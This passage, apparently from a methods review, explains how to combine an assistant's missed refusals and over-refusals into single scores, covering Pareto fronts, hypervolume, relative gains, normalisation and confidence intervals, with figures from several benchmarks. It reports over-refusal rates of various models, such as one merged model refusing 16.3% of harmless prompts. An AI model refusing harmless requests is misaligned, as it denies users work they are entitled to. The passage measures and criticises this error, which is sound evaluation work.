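A model can be on the Pareto front without being good. Of the five models whose error rates Al Hasan and Biswas list for OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon3 7B and DeepSeek-R1 7B are undominated. The DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic prompts, compared with 0.16% for Qwen. It is on the front only because it refused fewer harmless prompts, 0.26% compared with Qwen's 0.80%. If 1% of requests were toxic, DeepSeek would be the better choice only if an unsafe answer were less than 1.8 times as bad as an over-refusal.

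Some undominated set-ups are not the best choice for any value of w. For example, the fine-tuned model with the detailed prompt refuses 9.2% of safe prompts and 26.5% of unsafe ones. The company could refuse the same share of safe prompts and 46% of unsafe ones by sending a random 64% of requests to the starting model with the generic prompt and the other 36% to the fine-tuned model with no prompt. Nobody would run a support service that way, but the calculation shows that calling a method undominated is a weak claim.

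Many methods also have a setting that trades missed refusals for over-refusals, so a single point represents them poorly. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, stronger activation steering raised both refusal and over-refusal. The gap between the two was widest at intermediate strengths and then closed, so a comparison at full strength would make such a method look less selective than it can be. A fair comparison uses whole curves, for example by testing several prompts of increasing strictness against several training mixtures.

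### Hypervolume

Hypervolume turns a Pareto front back into a single number. With two measures, each result covers a rectangle that stretches from a chosen reference point to the result, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. If A = 1 − O is the share of permitted requests accepted, R is now also a share from 0 to 1, and the reference point is (a, b), then

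H = area of all points (x, y) with a ≤ x ≤ Aᵢ and b ≤ y ≤ Rᵢ for at least one result i

With a reference point of (0, 0), the starting model's three results cover a total area of 0.67. The detailed prompt covers 0.76 × 0.785, and the generic prompt adds (0.876 − 0.76) × 0.63. The fine-tuned model's three results cover an area of 0.25. With three measures, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

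If the company gives no credit to an assistant that accepts fewer than 85% of permitted requests, and so moves the reference point to (0.85, 0), the starting model's hypervolume becomes 0.016 and the fine-tuned model's 0.025. The ranking reverses although no result has changed. *APEX* (2026), a study of image generation, notes that the reference point affects how readers should interpret hypervolume. It uses the base model's scores as the reference for its main results and scores from early in training for its other analyses, so its hypervolumes aren't comparable across tables.

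The method is common in work on training models to be both helpful and harmless. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) plots average scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and reports that its fronts cover a larger area than those of competing methods. Reward models rate the text of a response, so a high harmlessness score does not measure how often a model refuses. A company would need to measure the two errors itself before using such a plot to choose an assistant.

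A method can have a large hypervolume and still add nothing to the available choices. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) searched for better "harnesses", meaning the code that builds a model's prompts, calls the model and reads its answers, and measured accuracy, safety and token use. An earlier system that optimised only accuracy had a hypervolume of 0.362, against 0.481 for theirs, but the earlier system's unique contribution was zero because other methods already covered everything it covered. In the PsychoSafe example, the fine-tuned model's hypervolume is 0.25, but adding its results to the starting model's raises the total by only 0.018.

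### Adding usefulness

Adding a score for usefulness can change which method ranks first, even when another method makes fewer refusal errors of both kinds. Wang and colleagues, who trained models to look up safety rules, ranked their methods by the harmonic mean of safety, acceptance of harmless requests and general reasoning. On the 4-billion-parameter model, standard reinforcement learning did slightly better on the first two, but their own version scored higher on reasoning and ranked first overall, 89.8 to 89.2. It also ranks first on a plain average of the three scores, so the result depends on including reasoning, not on using the harmonic mean. A company whose assistant never does mathematics could reasonably prefer the standard version.

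The choice of safety score can make a similar difference. Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models to get some of the skills of each. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) chose the proportions by averaging scores for following instructions, mathematics, coding, translation and refusing harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method ranked first of 11 on tests not used to choose the proportions. None of the five scores measured over-refusal, and their merged model refused 16.3% of 940 harmless prompts, the highest average rate of the 11 methods.

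Replacing the refusal rate with balanced accuracy moved Jeong and colleagues' method from first to second, behind one that had used 200 evaluations instead of 36. Its lead over that method on the safety score shrank from 23 points to 5. With no safety score, it came third. On Gemma 2 9B, the same changes barely affected its position. Jeong and colleagues also tried reducing the weight on safety. On Llama, lowering it from 1 to about 0.88 changed the highest-scoring of the 36 mixtures from one that included the safety-trained model to one that left it out.

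Usefulness can also count the same mistake twice. Suppose the company rates the quality of every reply to a billing question from 0 to 1 and gives refusals a zero. If the replies that do answer the question have an average quality Q, the usefulness score is

U = (1 − O) × Q

An average of R, 1 − O and U then penalises each over-refusal twice, in 1 − O and in U. The company could replace U with Q, but an assistant that refuses difficult questions would then be rated only on the easy ones. Leaving out 1 − O and averaging R with U would be simpler.

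PsychoSafe's overall score has a similar problem because two of its four criteria overlap. One is using a psychological strategy and the other is referring the user to outside help, but the strategies themselves include steering people towards support. Together, these two criteria account for 15.0 of the 20.2 points that the detailed prompt added to the starting model's overall score. Under the generic prompt, the fine-tuned model leads the starting model by 82.7 to 71.9 overall, but when only the other two criteria, refusal and fit with the user's situation, are averaged, the starting model leads by 81.6 to 79.6.

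### Percentages and normalised scores

Barmina and colleagues report that the detailed prompt improved the overall score by 28.1%. The score rose 20.2 points, from 71.85 to 92.03, and 28.1% is that rise relative to the starting score. The same rise would be a 50% gain from a starting score of 40, or a 100% gain from 20, so relative gains make methods look better when they are tested on weak starting models. The prompt also closed 72% of the gap between the starting score and 100. All three figures are correct, but a reader needs the starting score to tell from any of them how good the new score is.

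Relative gains are even harder to interpret on a scale that doesn't start at zero. In PsychoSafe, the rating for psychological strategy rose from 3.38 to 4.56 on a scale of 1 to 5, a gain of 34.8%. PsychoSafe converts this rating to a scale of 0 to 1 to calculate the overall score, which makes the same change a gain of about 50%. *PARM* (2025), a study of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, reports a 223.8% increase in how closely responses matched the requested balance. In both cases, the two scores being compared are more informative than the percentage.

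An average of relative gains can even have the wrong sign. Suppose training raises one model's refusal rate from 2% to 6% and lowers another's from 60% to 50%. The relative changes of +200% and −17% average to a gain of 92%, but the average refusal rate falls from 31% to 28%. Halloran's 2025 study had the same problem, with a large average improvement after DPO although the average strict refusal rate fell. Average rates describe the models as a group, while average relative gains mostly reflect the models that started near zero. PsychoSafe avoids this error in its overall score by averaging the scores on its four criteria before calculating the gain, which gives 28.1%. Averaging the four relative gains would give 25.9%.

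Researchers sometimes rescale each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1:

s′ = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Each method's score then depends on which others are in the comparison. If the company compares only the generic and detailed prompts on the starting model, each is best on one measure and worst on the other, so both average 0.5. Adding the starting model with no prompt raises the generic prompt to 0.60 and leaves the detailed one at 0.5. If the company also adds a model that refuses everything and one that answers everything, the scale returns to the original 0 to 100%, and the detailed prompt scores 0.77 against 0.75 for the generic one. The ranking of the two prompts changes each time, although their error rates stay the same. Using fixed limits for the scale, such as 0% and 100%, avoids this problem.

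The choice of test can change how models rank even before their scores are combined. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared over-refusal rankings from its own generated questions with those from existing tests, and models moved by an average of 2.65 places and by as many as 7. In its results, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation across their 21 models. When the correlation is as strong as 0.84, gains on one measure tend to cancel losses on the other, so the models' averages can be very close and their ranking can depend on small differences and noise.

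### Uncertainty in a combined score

A combined score includes the random error of each of its components, but papers often report it to two decimal places without a confidence interval. On XSTest, the detailed prompt's balanced accuracy is about 2 points higher. The standard error of that difference is 2.8 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so the test doesn't show which prompt is better by this measure. A paired analysis would probably give a smaller error because both runs used the same questions, but it would need the individual responses.

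The break-even ratio is even less certain. On the same assumption, the 95% interval around 74 runs from about 30 to 190. Uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether a prompt meets a cap. With the generic prompt, the model over-refused on 31 of 250 prompts (12.4%), with an interval of roughly 9% to 17%, so the company can't be confident that the rate meets a 15% cap.

Jeong and colleagues measured how easily such errors change a decision. They redrew their test questions at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and picked the best of the 36 mixtures each time. On Gemma, the two leading mixtures had average scores of 65.34 and 65.19, and the winner changed in 40.9% of the redraws. Only one of the two contained the safety-trained model, so the choice to include it rested on a difference of 0.15 points.

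### When a single score is worth having

The company can deploy only one assistant to answer a given customer, so it has to weigh the errors against each other at some point. Without a single score, whoever reads the table does this privately, so nobody else can question the weights, and they may shift to suit a favourite method. Automated prompt searches also need a rule for choosing between candidates.

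Mukherjee and Tanjim give some evidence that a combined score can produce better results than handling each goal in turn. Their search maximised

accuracy + safety − λ × tokens

with λ set so that saving 1,000 tokens was worth one percentage point of accuracy. On requests that tested safety, half of the safety score came from refusing unsafe requests and half from helping with harmless ones, so the search couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Compared with a search that improved accuracy first and token use second, it reached a higher average score (0.611 against 0.584) and used 95 fewer tokens per example. The model that rewrote the code could still see the separate scores and detailed records of each run. When it received scores without those records, safety fell from 0.781 to 0.754.

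The weights in the combined score still affected which system looked best. DSPy, an existing tool for optimising prompts, was slightly more accurate across the seven skill tests, at 0.542 to 0.539, but used 2,229 tokens per example compared with 672. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute its lower combined score to those extra tokens. A company that handles few requests and needs accuracy might give token use little weight.

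A weighted error score with stated weights is usually the best single score for a decision, because managers can argue about w in terms of customers and harm. They should settle the weights, and any cap, before they see the results, and publish R and O with the score so that others can apply different weights. They don't need to agree on an exact value of w. If 5% of requests are forbidden and the XSTest rates apply, the generic prompt scores best for values of w between about 4 and 14, and the detailed prompt between about 14 and 67. Managers who disagree over whether a missed refusal is 20 or 60 times as bad as an over-refusal would still choose the detailed prompt. If their estimates ranged from 5 to 30, they would have to resolve the disagreement before choosing a prompt.
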